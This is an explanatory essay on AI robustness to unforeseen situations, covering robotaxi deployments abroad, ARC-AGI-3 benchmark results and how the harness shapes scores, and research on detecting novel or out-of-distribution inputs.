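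Besides preparing to drive on the left, Waymo spent months working with the emergency services, according to an executive quoted in the journalist Saskia Koopman's *How do you teach a robotaxi London?* In Tokyo, a local taxi company's drivers have been collecting data for Waymo since April 2025. On 20 October 2026, CNA's *Waymo to launch autonomous ride-hailing in Madrid next year* reported that Waymo still aimed to launch in London that year and in Tokyo in 2027.

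Uber and Wayve, which is based in London, launched the city's first self-driving taxis. Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) describes a service with a driver ready to intervene. UA.News' *Uber launches Britain’s first autonomous taxi service in London* relays a user's report that one car stopped behind a vehicle parked in Whitehall, apparently mistaking it for the end of a queue. The safety driver had to steer around it. Since the model can make such a mistake in Wayve's home city, a mistake abroad is not necessarily due to the change of country.

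Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. An independent reviewer for The Driven, an Australian website, tried Tesla's system in Melbourne and rural Victoria and thought it handled the roads "incredibly well" for a first release. But a short drive cannot show how often rare failures happen. Someone who drives for ten hours without a serious error can be 95 per cent confidant only that such errors happen less often than once every three hours and 20 minutes on average.

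### Whether a successful move would refute the argument

In the example, an American-trained system drives on British roads with no British data. None of these launches tested that. The closest case is Wayve's first drives in America with a system trained in Britain, and the results support the paper's caution. But according to Wayve's figures, 500 hours of local driving closed most of the performance gap without extensive re-engineering. By the test used on the river engineer's model, the main fault was missing data.

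Even if a driving system trained only in America drove perfectly in Britain, that would not show that it can handle events its designers did not anticipate, because its engineers would know that British traffic keeps left. The car's cameras and steering can also handle a road with traffic on the left. Driving on the left is therefore an event the system has not seen, but not an unknown unknown. Engineers could even prepare the system for it in America by mirroring its training videos and correcting the writing on the signs.

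The comparison with people has the same weakness. A tourist from Chicago knows which side the British drive on and can read about roundabouts before she arrives. She has less practice than a Londoner, but she expects these differences.

A better test would use things that did not exist when training ended. Researchers could freeze a driving model for several years, then record how it handles the vehicles, road layouts and habits that have appeared since. Uzunoglu and colleagues similarly tested language models on materials added to a database after a cut-off date. A car could pass without recognising a new kind of vehicle, as long as it slowed down and kept its distance, because the authors' definition allows for graceful failure.

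### Abilities that the objective does not mention

Defenders of current methods can reply that training may produce abilities that its mathematics does not describe. In *meta-learning*, a program trains on many tasks so that it learns new ones faster. A driving model that had adapted to twenty countries might learn to adapt to a twenty-first, even if no engineer had listed that country's customs.

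Lehman and colleagues answer that a researcher still has to choose the collection of tasks. A program that has encountered every kind of task in the collection many times will do best by identifying the kind it faces and applying the solution it already knows. It gains nothing from being able to invent solutions to new kinds of tasks.

This is right about the objective, but the paper's comparison with natural selection makes it less worrying. Natural selection never rewarded anyone for driving a car, yet people can drive. A narrow objective can produce broad abilities if the training is varied enough, and only experiments can show whether meta-learning does this. Wayve offers slight evidence that it might. The company says in a press release that combining data from Britain, America and Germany improved driving in each region more than local data alone. If so, experience transfers between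 countries, though all three were in the training data.

*Foundation models* are a harder case for Lehman and colleagues. Developers train these models on very broad data, such as much of the text on the internet, and then adapt them to many uses. They are useful in many situations that nobody planned for, even though the theory behind their training assumes a world that does not change. Lehman and colleagues see no contradiction, because they suggest that, with enough data, much of what people do with language lies between examples the model has already seen, in a highly abstract sense, so a large network can fill in the gaps. They call this "an incredible scientific and philosophical discovery".

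They also accept that a foundation model may learn something about unknown unknowns from its training text, which includes examples of human reasoning and probably Knight's own work. A model might therefore handle surprises better if someone prompts it to consider them. They describe a model's ability to learn from examples in a prompt as a kind of meta-learning that nobody designed.

Still, they doubt this is enough, because filling in gaps can be the wrong response to something new. In their example, a network has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of the cap. The network may judge an unfamiliar species safe because its cap measurements resemble those of edible ones, but a prudent person would leave the mushroom alone because it is unfamiliar.

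A similar problem could affect the fine-tuning of foundation models. Developers often use a second model, trained on people's preferences, to score the first model's answers. An original answer may get a poor score, even if it is correct, because it is so unlike the second model's training data. Lehman and colleagues propose this as a hypothesis to test.

Their evidence that foundation models are fragile includes prompts that trick models into breaking their rules, small errors that build up over long tasks, and poor results on puzzles designed to be new to the model (the later ARC-AGI-3 benchmark extends this idea). They acknowledge that such failures are "a moving target", so examples from early 2025 are weak evidence about later models.

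### What evolution pays for robustness

Evolution succeeds partly through mass extinction and an enormous number of trials. People notice the invasive species that clog their water pipes but rarely hear about those that died in the ballast tank. The paper mentions the coelacanth, a fish that has persisted for 400 million years, but also the trilobites, which died out after thriving for more than 200 million years.

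A long record of survival can be pure luck. If a million lineages each have an even chance of surviving each of ten catastrophes, nearly 1,000 of them will survive all ten, but each of those will still have only an even chance of surviving the eleventh.

The filter is more useful if some lineages are sturdier than others. If half of the million have a 90 per cent chance of surviving each catastrophe and the other half have a 50 per cent chance, about 174,000 sturdy lineages and 490 fragile ones will remain after ten catastrophes. Almost all the survivors are sturdy, and nobody had to predict any of the catastrophes. Lehman and colleagues have this process in mind, and it is an advantage over anticipate-and-train.

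However, it works only if the next catastrophe exposes the same weaknesses as the earlier ones, so evolution, too, depends on the future resembling the past in some respect. It is also very wasteful, since about 65 per cent of the sturdy lineages in this example died out. A car company could not accept such losses on public roads, where eliminating a bad design might mean a fatal crash.

Lehman and colleagues suggest training many different policies that all work well in ordinary conditions, then discarding those that fail on unusual tests. They are not arguing for the standard algorithms that imitate evolution, most of which search for the best solution to a fixed problem and soon produce nearly uniform populations. Their approach would keep some of evolution's variety without its casualties, but a person or a language model would have to devise the tests, which would still require some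 anticipation.

They also suggest training foundation models on data in the order in which it appeared, so that competing models can be repeatedly tested on a period they have not seen. A driving company could adapt this by training several models on recordings up to one year, testing them on the next year's recordings, and keeping those that performed best. The tests would then include real changes on the road that no one had to anticipate. But a recording shows only how other road users responded to the car that made it, so it cannot fully test a model that would have driven differently.

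## ARC-AGI-3 and the test of tasks no developer has seen

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet distinguishes *system-centric generalization*, which is success in situations new to the system, from *developer-aware generalization*, which is success in situations new to both the system and the people who built it. If a driving system trained only in America coped with British roads, it would show only the first kind, because its engineers already know that the British keep left. Chollet later helped to create ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small video games without instructions, to test the second kind. When it came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored half a per cent. In September a newer model scored 99.9 per cent, though under easier test conditions.

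### When the developers know the answer

Developers can build what they know into a system, so its success on a new problem may reflect only their foresight. One of Chollet's examples is ANALOGY, a program from the 1960s that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Each puzzle could be new to the program, but its programmer had already worked out how to solve puzzles of that type. Chollet distinguishes generalizing to problems new to the system from generalizing to problems new to its developers as well, and notes that the two are the same if the developers count as part of the system.

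If designers must anticipate every event, a system should fail when it encounters one they didn't consider. Only situations new to the designers can test this claim.

Chollet also ranks systems by how far they can generalize beyond what they know. *Local generalization* means handling new examples from a familiar source, such as new photographs of cats and dogs, which he calls adaptation to known unknowns. *Broad generalization* covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations that the creators could not have foreseen. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would have it. *Extreme generalization* extends to entirely new kinds of task, and in 2019 the only examples were humans and possibly some other animals. Chollet describes the last two levels as adaptation to unknown unknowns, by which he means tasks that nobody prepared the system for, even if they appear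 on a familiar screen. Dietterich's definition instead depends on what the system's models can represent.

Tasks can be more or less new to developers. Chollet treats a new level of a known video game as one more sample from a known source. A new game in a known format is less familiar, and a format that nobody has published is less familiar still. Much of the disagreement about ARC-AGI-3 is about where its games fall on this scale.

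### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the test's design. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, which the foundation defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Each game displays a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. Nobody tells the player what the actions do or how to win, and the game does not advance while the player thinks.

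Each game has several levels. The first is easy enough to win by accident, and in the game ls20 random play wins it once in 355 attempts. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The designers based every game on a short list of ideas that people seem to have without schooling: objects persist and collide, shapes can be symmetrical or enclosed, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. They left out words, digits and recognisable pictures. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined.

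The foundation published 25 games and kept 110 private, 55 for testing companies' models and 55 for a competition. The private games are harder, and their rules overlap little with those of the public ones. To test a company's model, the foundation has to send the games to outside servers, so it accepts a small risk of leaks.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, it means that people have solved every game, not that a typical person could. For each level, the human baseline h is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it. An AI that completes the level in a actions gets:

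level score = (h/a)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as people therefore scores 25 per cent. ARC Prize stops an AI once it has used five times as many actions as people. It also caps the ratio h/a at 1.15, so that one lucky shortcut cannot dominate the result. Later levels carry more weight, so in a five-level game the first level is worth 1/15 of the score and the last is worth 5/15. An unfinished level scores nothing. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games by this formula.

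### One game from the first move

A language model reads and writes text, so it needs other software, called a *harness*, to describe the screen to it and carry out the moves it chooses. The harness also determines which tools the model can use and what information carries over from one request to the next, as The Next Web explains in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize describes how GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest released model, played the public game tu93 with a harness that let it write and run code.

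1. The game resembles a maze, so Astra began with a program for finding routes through it.
2. The maze contains guards, and a route is useless if a guard stops the player, so Astra wrote a second program with rules for combat.
3. Other figures patrol the maze. A corridor that is clear now may be blocked a few moves later, so a third program modelled their movements.
4. A fourth program compared what Astra expected to see with what appeared on the screen. A mismatch meant that one of its rules was wrong.

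Human testers had no code interpreter or notepad, so ARC Prize treats this result as the combined performance of the model and its tools. In the main tests, Astra had no such tools and relied on notes. In another game, s5i5, it wrote down the coordinates of the controls that rotated coloured pieces or changed their length, then wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1".

### What the harness adds to the score

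These are the main results for companies' models on the 55 private games. The 1.5 per cent comes from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, and the 30.16 per cent from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, revised in April | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | ARC Prize's own | 0.50% |
| About the start of June | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | ARC Prize's own | 1.5% |
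| July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | ARC Prize's own | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | ARC Prize's own | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | ARC Prize's own ("Standard") | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The March score is very low even for a beginner. A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game, as efficiently as people do, would have scored 6.7 per cent. Scores from different dates are not strictly comparable. When ARC Prize tested Opus 4.8, it changed its instructions to invite models to carry notes forward. Because of the cost, it did not retest the six earlier models.

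OpenAI's larger complaint, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), was that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept Sol's reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoids settings specific to one provider in order to compare models fairly.

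ARC Prize now publishes results from both kinds of harness. The Standard harness compares models by giving every company's model the same minimal interface. Each model chooses which notes to keep, so the results depend partly on whether it writes down the right things. The Provider Adapter uses features the provider designed to keep the model's hidden reasoning and condense long conversations. It measures how well the model plays when it can remember its earlier reasoning.

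The Next Web, correcting its earlier coverage, points out that the right figures for comparing Astra with Sol are 62.7 and 7.8 per cent. The 99.9 per cent seems more relevant to whether a system can learn a game that nobody prepared it for, because a human player also remembers why she made her last move. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. That may be a fair requirement for AGI, but a system that needs a good memory can still cope with the unforeseen.

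Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. That criticism seems overstated for this test. ARC Prize says the adapter manages memory and gives no hints about any game. Astra scored between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent with the adapter at all six levels of reasoning effort, so choosing the best run made little difference. With the Standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent.

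Since the same model gained 37 points from a change of harness, many of its failures came from poor memory of the game rather than from being unable to work out new rules. Similarly, The Next Web mentions that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2 per cent to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia. But memory does not explain everything, because Sol scored only 38.3 per cent with similar help, on the easier public games. Astra was a better model, though the scores do not show whether this was due to its data, size or training method.

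### What OpenAI could have foreseen

The result is good evidence against the simple claim that a model can only do what its developers prepared it to do. Astra must have finished all 55 games in its best run, since failing only the last level of a ten-level game would have lowered its score by 0.3 points. No one has shown that Astra or OpenAI's engineers had seen those games beforehand. With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, called Astra "a meaningful step change" in a statement OpenAI published at the launch.

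Some support comes from outside puzzle tests. OpenAI cites a demonstration in which Sol beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after Sol's training data ended. But the game is a sequel to a popular card game, so much of it would have been familiar.

A sceptic can answer that the developers foresaw nearly everything about ARC-AGI-3 except the rules of each private game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes the release of three sample games in July 2025, more than a year before Astra. By the spring of 2026, anyone could read about the grid, the colours, the actions, the scoring and the list of basic ideas. A company could have used one model to invent thousands of similar games, then trained the next model on them.

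The foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. A model can generate such puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results until it has practised on puzzles similar to almost all those in the private set. While taking one of these tests, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and 6 magenta. Those are the test's colour codes, but the instructions had mentioned neither the codes nor the test. *ARC-AGI-3* says the model's earlier exposure to the test material may have been deliberate or incidental.

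Nobody has published comparable evidence about Astra. ARC Prize bars harnesses made for the test from its official results, but it cannot inspect a company's training data. It checks each new game for novelty by comparing it with existing video games and the rest of the collection, but it could not include games that a company had generated privately. ARC Prize's report on Astra does not address whether OpenAI trained it on similar games. OpenAI was studying the test, because it published an analysis of Sol's play five weeks before Astra's launch. But the two settings it recommended were general features of its products, and analysing a model's failures is different from training a model on imitations of the games.

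The foundation has shown how much developers can raise scores when they know the games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a score of 95.3 per cent on the public games for a "Human Intelligence Harness", into which the foundation put as much human knowledge as it could. In another experiment, researchers built harnesses for three public games and then tried them on the full public set, which they had not seen. With one of these harnesses, from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from zero to 97.1 per cent on a version of the game TR87 but stayed at zero on BP35. Neither game was among the three targets, so the preparation seems to have carried over to some unseen games and not to others, although the foundation concludes that it does not carry over.

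Even if OpenAI trained Astra on invented games, Astra would still have had to discover the rules of the 55 private ones. In Chollet's terms, that would be generalization across a broad category of related tasks. It would not show that Astra could handle an entirely new kind of task, because the developers would have anticipated this category.

OpenAI did not need to list guards or patrols among the things a game might contain, because a language model can represent a guard by describing it in a sentence or a few lines of code. Astra could also work out a game's rule and use it, whereas the river engineer's catch-all outcome, a flood by any route, could not identify the route. The no-free-lunch theorem does not rule this out, because the games' designers built all of them from ideas that people find natural, and human writing is full of those ideas.

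A new format would help settle the dispute, because models should do well on it from the first day if broad training is enough. ARC-AGI-3 is a discouraging precedent, since models that had done well on the earlier puzzles initially scored below 1 per cent on it. But the foundation designs each test to measure what current AI still lacks, so the low starting score partly reflects how the foundation chooses tasks. Tasks chosen without regard to how AI systems perform would make a fairer test.

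The foundation said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and repeated this after Astra's result. It gave the reason that the games have a narrow format, fixed goals and rules that always work the same way. Mike Knoop, one of its founders, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

### No second attempt

These features also make a new game a poor substitute for a rare event in the world. A player learns what a guard does by running into one. Some games have an undo key, and ls20 gives the player three lives. Every action has an immediate result, and the same action always has the same effect in the same situation, so one mistake can teach a rule for the rest of the game. Uber's test car in Tempe detected a woman 5.6 seconds before hitting her, and it could not try a response and then undo it.

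The games also allow unlimited thinking, since the score counts actions and ignores the time or computing spent between them. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, compared with roughly $13 for each human attempt before bonuses. Counting actions is a sensible way to measure how much experience a player needs, but it doesn't measure whether a system can work out what is happening quickly enough to act, as a self-driving car must in traffic.

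Fifty-five games are too few to show that a model is reliable enough for a dangerous setting. Even if Astra finished all of them, its true failure rate on games of this kind could still be as high as 5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, and that rate could be ruinous for a flood defence or a bank. Nobody chose the games to exploit Astra's weaknesses, whereas KataGo's attackers deliberately targeted its weaknesses.

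The test also gave Astra clear signs that there was something to learn. Its instructions described the task to every model as a game it should try to win, and an unfamiliar screen was an obvious reason to explore. The river engineer gets no such notice when the water bypasses her gauge. She could benefit from an ability to learn new rules only after something made her suspect that the old ones no longer applied.

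## Recognising inputs that belong to no known category

*Novelty detection* means recognising that an input is unlike anything in a model's training data. If a model could do this reliably, its builders would not need to anticipate every event, because the model could stop or refer unfamiliar inputs to a person. Current detectors work well when new inputs look very different from the training data, but they miss many that look similar. Builders must also decide which differences matter and how the system should respond to them.

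### A classifier with 54 answers

Biologists judge the health of a stream partly by the insects that live in it. The US Environmental Protection Agency surveys streams every year, and experts must identify each specimen at least to its genus, the level above species. To save them work, Dietterich and his colleagues at Oregon State University trained a classifier on photographs of 54 groups of stoneflies, caddisflies and mayflies. Dietterich (2024) reports in *AI in Open Worlds* that entomologists collected 100 specimens from each group and that the classifier was about 90 per cent accurate.

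A classifier trained on 54 groups of stoneflies, caddisflies and mayflies assigned every image to one of those groups, even if the image showed a twig. A net dragged through a stream picks up leaves, twigs and worms, as well as insects from outside the 54 groups. The United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insect, and the world has about 76,000.

The researchers tried rejecting images when the classifier had low confidence. They found the confidence threshold at which the classifier rejected the same share of familiar insects as it accepted of novel objects. That share, called the *equal error rate*, was more than 20 per cent. Given 1,000 familiar insects and 200 novel objects, the classifier would reject more than 200 of the insects and count more than 40 of the novel objects as insects. Dietterich considered the classifier unusable without a better solution.

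Low confidence is a poor sign of novelty because of how a classifier computes its probabilities. It first gives each category k a score ℓₖ, called a *logit*, and then converts the scores:

P(category k) = exp(ℓₖ) / (sum of exp(ℓ) over all categories)

Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. With two categories, scores of 10 and 5 give the first a probability of 99.3 per cent, and so do scores of 2 and −3. A twig that matches every category badly can therefore still get a confident label if it matches one less badly than the rest.

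### Setting the alarm

A separate detector can give each input x an *anomaly score* A(x), and the system rejects the input if the score exceeds a threshold τ. The score might be the distance from x to the nearest training example. An experimental self-driving van of the early 1990s instead used a network that predicted a steering angle from the camera image and also reconstructed the image. A poor reconstruction suggested that the steering angle was unreliable.

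A lower threshold for rejecting inputs catches more novel ones but also rejects more familiar ones. Dietterich's group trained a detector on examples of the letters A and B, then tested whether it could distinguish new As and Bs from the letters C to Z. The detector had to reject half of the As and Bs to miss fewer than 5 per cent of the other letters.

Even a much better detector can produce mostly false alarms if novel inputs are rare. Suppose that one input in 1,000 is novel, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of novel inputs and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of familiar ones. Out of 100,000 inputs:

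| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 novel inputs | 95 | 5 |
| 99,900 familiar inputs | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, about 2 per cent, are real. To make half of them real, the builders would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent without missing any more novel inputs.

Even with so many false alarms, the detector is worth using if a miss does more than about 53 times as much harm as an unnecessary stop, because it prevents 95 misses and causes 4,995 such stops. A stop does little harm if it only means sending a photograph to an entomologist, but a car that screened ten images a second would get a false alarm every two seconds on average.

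Detection is easier if the system can wait and examine many inputs together. One twig may look like a mayfly, but 1,000 photographs from a new river may have a noticeably different mix of colours and shapes from the previous 1,000. Engineers call this *change-point detection*. It always involves a delay, which is acceptable in a yearly survey of streams but not when the system must react to a single pedestrian.

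### House numbers that a model found more probable than dogs

A *generative model* learns the distribution of its training data, so it can estimate how probable a new image is. By 1994, researchers had proposed detecting novelty by rejecting images with a low probability. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that this method can fail badly. It failed when they trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then showed it photographs of house numbers.

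The results are in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more probable image. New photographs from CIFAR-10 averaged 3.464 and images of house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. Glow therefore gave a typical house number a higher probability density than a typical photograph of the kind it had trained on, by a factor with almost a thousand digits. A detector that rejected improbable images would have rejected photographs of the kind Glow had trained on before it rejected house numbers.

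The same thing happened when Glow was trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and with two other types of generative model. Averaging five separately trained copies of Glow did not help. In the reverse experiment, a model trained on house numbers behaved as expected and did not assign higher probabilities to pictures of animals and vehicles.

The same thing happens with the river engineer's bell curve, which gives the highest density to a fifty-year record in which the river peaks at exactly 3 metres every year. That density is about 70 billion times that of a typical record, although any engineer who saw the record would suspect a broken gauge. Irregular records together have nearly all the probability because there are so many more of them.

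Nalisnick and colleagues explain their result similarly. House numbers have nearly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less, so they "sit inside" the CIFAR-10 distribution. Making any of the images greyer raised its density, and images of a single colour scored highest of all. For a simplified version of Glow, they derived an approximate formula for how far the average log density of house numbers exceeds that of CIFAR-10:

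(12.3α₁² + 6.5α₂² + 14.5α₃²) / 2σ²

The three numbers are the differences in variance between the two collections, one for each colour channel. The α values depend on the network's weights, and σ² is the variance of the bell curve the model is built on. Since squares cannot be negative, the model assigns house numbers at least as high a probability whatever weights the network learns.

The fault therefore lies more in the builders' choice of score than in the training. Glow was trained to give its training images a high density, and it did, but density turned out to be a bad measure of familiarity. The builders could also reject images with unusually high density. That would catch the house numbers and the broken gauge, but it would miss any novel images with normal density.

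Another remedy is to show the model other images during training, so that it learns to separate them from the familiar ones. Nalisnick and colleagues report that other researchers reduced the problem with house numbers this way. The extra images need to resemble, in the right way, the novelty that later turns up, but they don't need to be examples of it.

### An elephant with wings

Many detectors use an ordinary image classifier instead of a generative model. The classifier's network first converts an image into a list of features, where each feature zⱼ is a number that is usually high when some visual pattern is present. The logit for category k is a weighted sum of these features:

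ℓₖ = w₁ₖz₁ + w₂ₖz₂ + w₃ₖz₃ + …

A simple detector treats an image as novel if its largest logit is low. Researchers often judge detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen novel image gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In one test with 80 known categories and 20 novel ones, detection by the largest logit scored 0.72 and detection by the largest probability scored 0.67. Two standard detectors that look for outliers among the features did no better than guessing, scoring 0.51 and 0.44.

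Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, propose that the largest logit helps detect novel objects mainly because they lack familiar features, not because the network detects anything new about them. In one of their networks, images from known categories strongly activated about ten features on average, compared with six for those from novel categories.

To test which features were responsible, they trained a classifier on eight categories, including dogs, boats and trains, and kept back seven others, including cats and buses. They then blurred the object in each image but left the background sharp. If blurring made a feature less active, the feature must have been responding to the object.

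For the novel image with the lowest top score, features that respond to the presence of an object and count in favour of the category accounted for 6.2 points of the drop in that score compared with familiar images. All the other relevant features together accounted for 1.3 points. Across 857 novel images, the same type of feature explained nearly all the variation in the scores.

If the hypothesis is right, this kind of detector would fail to flag an elephant with wings as novel, because the animal has all the familiar features and the classifier ignores the wings. It might also wrongly flag an ordinary elephant half hidden behind a tree, because some of its familiar features are missing.

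The training objective is again part of the cause, because it rewards only features that help a classifier separate its known categories. A network trained only to tell elephants from boats may never learn to represent a wing. Dietterich suggests training the features on as many images as possible, from far more categories than the task includes. Such a network might never have seen a Onewheel, an electric board with a single large wheel, but it would probably have features that could distinguish one from a skateboard.

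### Near and far novelty

Recent benchmark results depend heavily on the type of novelty. Researchers often use OpenOOD, a standard set of tests that divides novel images into near ones, which resemble the known categories, and far ones, which do not. *AOE* (2026) describes a common measure, FPR95, which is the share of novel images that a detector wrongly accepts as familiar when it is set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images.

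*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports these results for a detector based on a model trained on both images and text:

| Known categories | Novel images | Novel images missed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, 1,000 categories | NINCO (near) | 60.9% | 0.842 |
| ImageNet-1K | Textures (far) | 18.2% | 0.967 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 categories | CIFAR-10 (near) | 60.1% | 0.842 |
| CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits (far) | 0.01% | 0.9997 |
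| CIFAR-10, 10 categories | CIFAR-100 (near) | 37.3% | 0.918 |
| CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits (far) | 0.00% | 1.000 |

Telling a handwritten digit from a photograph of a horse is essentially a solved problem. A new species of mayfly is much more like the near cases, where the detector missed between a third and two thirds of novel images. The base-rate example assumed a miss rate of only 5 per cent. With NINCO's miss rate of 60.9 per cent and the same false-alarm rate, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real.

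The test may also overstate the detector's ability. Models of this type learn from enormous numbers of captioned pictures, which probably include many of the "novel" categories, even though those categories are missing from the list of answers. A good score therefore does not show that the model would recognise an object invented after its training as novel.

Progress on near novelty seems slow. *RankOOD* (2025) compares 34 methods. With the TinyImageNet collection as the known set, its own method improves the best earlier AUROC for near novelty by only 0.5 per cent, though it reduces FPR95 by 4.3 per cent. Methods also tend to do well on some collections and badly on others. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes strong biases of this kind in several existing methods and presents its own as stable on average, though not always the best.

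Detection performance depends on the network as well as the detector attached to it. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) uses a single network design for all 56 of its models because differences in inductive bias between designs can affect performance. A developer therefore cannot assume that a detector will keep its published score on a different network or on different images.

### When detection cannot be learned

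Some of these failures are unavoidable without further assumptions. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves several theorems about when a detector can learn from familiar examples alone. A longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), gives the conditions in detail.

The theorems concern a collection of possible worlds, each with one distribution of familiar inputs and one of novel inputs. A learning algorithm receives a sample of familiar inputs, with no indication of which world they came from. Detection is *learnable* if, as the sample grows, some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error achievable by any of its candidate detectors, with a guarantee that covers every world in the collection.

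If the collection includes every possible world, detection is not learnable for any set of candidate detectors that can divide inputs into familiar and novel in more than one way. One reason is that the familiar and novel distributions overlap in some worlds, so the same image could belong to either.

Ruling out overlap isn't enough. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is still not learnable over all the worlds without overlap if three conditions hold:

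- For every possible input, at least one candidate detector would call it novel.
- The candidates have a finite *VC dimension*, which means there is a limit to how many inputs they can sort in every possible way.
- There is no limit to how many different inputs a candidate can accept as familiar.

Neural networks of a fixed size normally meet these conditions when their inputs can vary continuously. This is surprising because, in ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension guarantees that a learner with enough examples will do nearly as well as the best classifier it could have chosen.

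Recognising inputs from unknown categories is difficult because a sample of familiar inputs doesn't show everything a known category can include. If the insect classifier's training photographs show green and brown mayflies from one genus, a new yellow mayfly could belong to that genus or to another one. The photographs are equally consistent with both possibilities, so any detector must be wrong in one of them. More photographs would settle this case but leave others unresolved.

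The theorem is a worst-case result, so detectors need not fail on the novelties they usually meet. Fang and colleagues also identify exceptions to it. In the worlds without overlap, detection is learnable for standard neural networks if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are 256³⁰⁷² possible CIFAR-10 images, far too many for the result to be of much practical help. They also show that if the inputs are bounded and there are only finitely many possible distributions of familiar inputs, detection is learnable exactly when, for each of those distributions, a single candidate can do nearly as well as possible on the familiar inputs and on every kind of novelty that might accompany them.

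Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. Unlike Fang and colleagues, they let the required number of examples depend on the world. Ruling out overlap is still not enough, but a detector can succeed if its builders also know that every novel input lies more than some distance τ from every possible familiar one. The detector can then accept any input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It will never accept a novel input, and its false alarms will become rarer as the training data cover more of the familiar inputs.

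This proof shows that the builders need not imagine a twig or a new species, but they must supply a measure of distance and a value for τ. No value of τ would work for the insects if distance were measured on raw pixels, because two species can look almost identical while two photographs of one specimen from different angles look very different. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may succeed in practice because real data and benchmarks happen to have convenient properties of this kind.

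### Searching for confident mistakes

A detector will miss some errors, so builders can also search for them before anyone relies on the model. In 2016, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues developed an algorithm to find confident errors, such as a classifier labelling a white dog a cat. It groups the model's confident predictions by similar features, selects a few from each group for a person to check, and then directs more of the checking to the groups where errors turn up.

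This saves a lot of work if the errors cluster. Suppose a model makes 10,000 confident predictions and 100 of them are wrong. A person who checks 500 at random will find about five errors. Now suppose the predictions fall into 20 groups of 500, and 80 of the errors are in one group, the white dogs. A person who checks ten from each group has about an 83 per cent chance of finding at least one error among the white dogs. Spending the remaining 300 checks on that group would then reveal about 48 more.

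The algorithm can only find clusters that its features can describe. If the features record an animal's shape but not its colour, the white dogs will be spread over many clusters. People can supply information that the features leave out, which was the idea behind CATS4ML, a challenge that Google opened to the public in 2021. Participants searched a large collection of photographs for ones they expected image-recognition models to mislabel with high confidence.

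This kind of search can find a missing category as well as an unseen event. A person who checks the insect classifier's confident answers will notice a twig even though "twig" is not among the 54 options. But if every photograph came from the same streams as the training data, she would not find an insect that lives elsewhere.

### When the anomaly is the discovery

Physicists often hope to find something their model leaves out, since it may be a new particle or force. A single rare event is weak evidence of this, so they usually look for more events of some kind than the accepted theory predicts. To help find such an excess, they can train a classifier to tell real data from data simulated with that theory. If it does better than chance on examples it was not trained on, the two sets differ in some way, and nobody had to specify the difference in advance.

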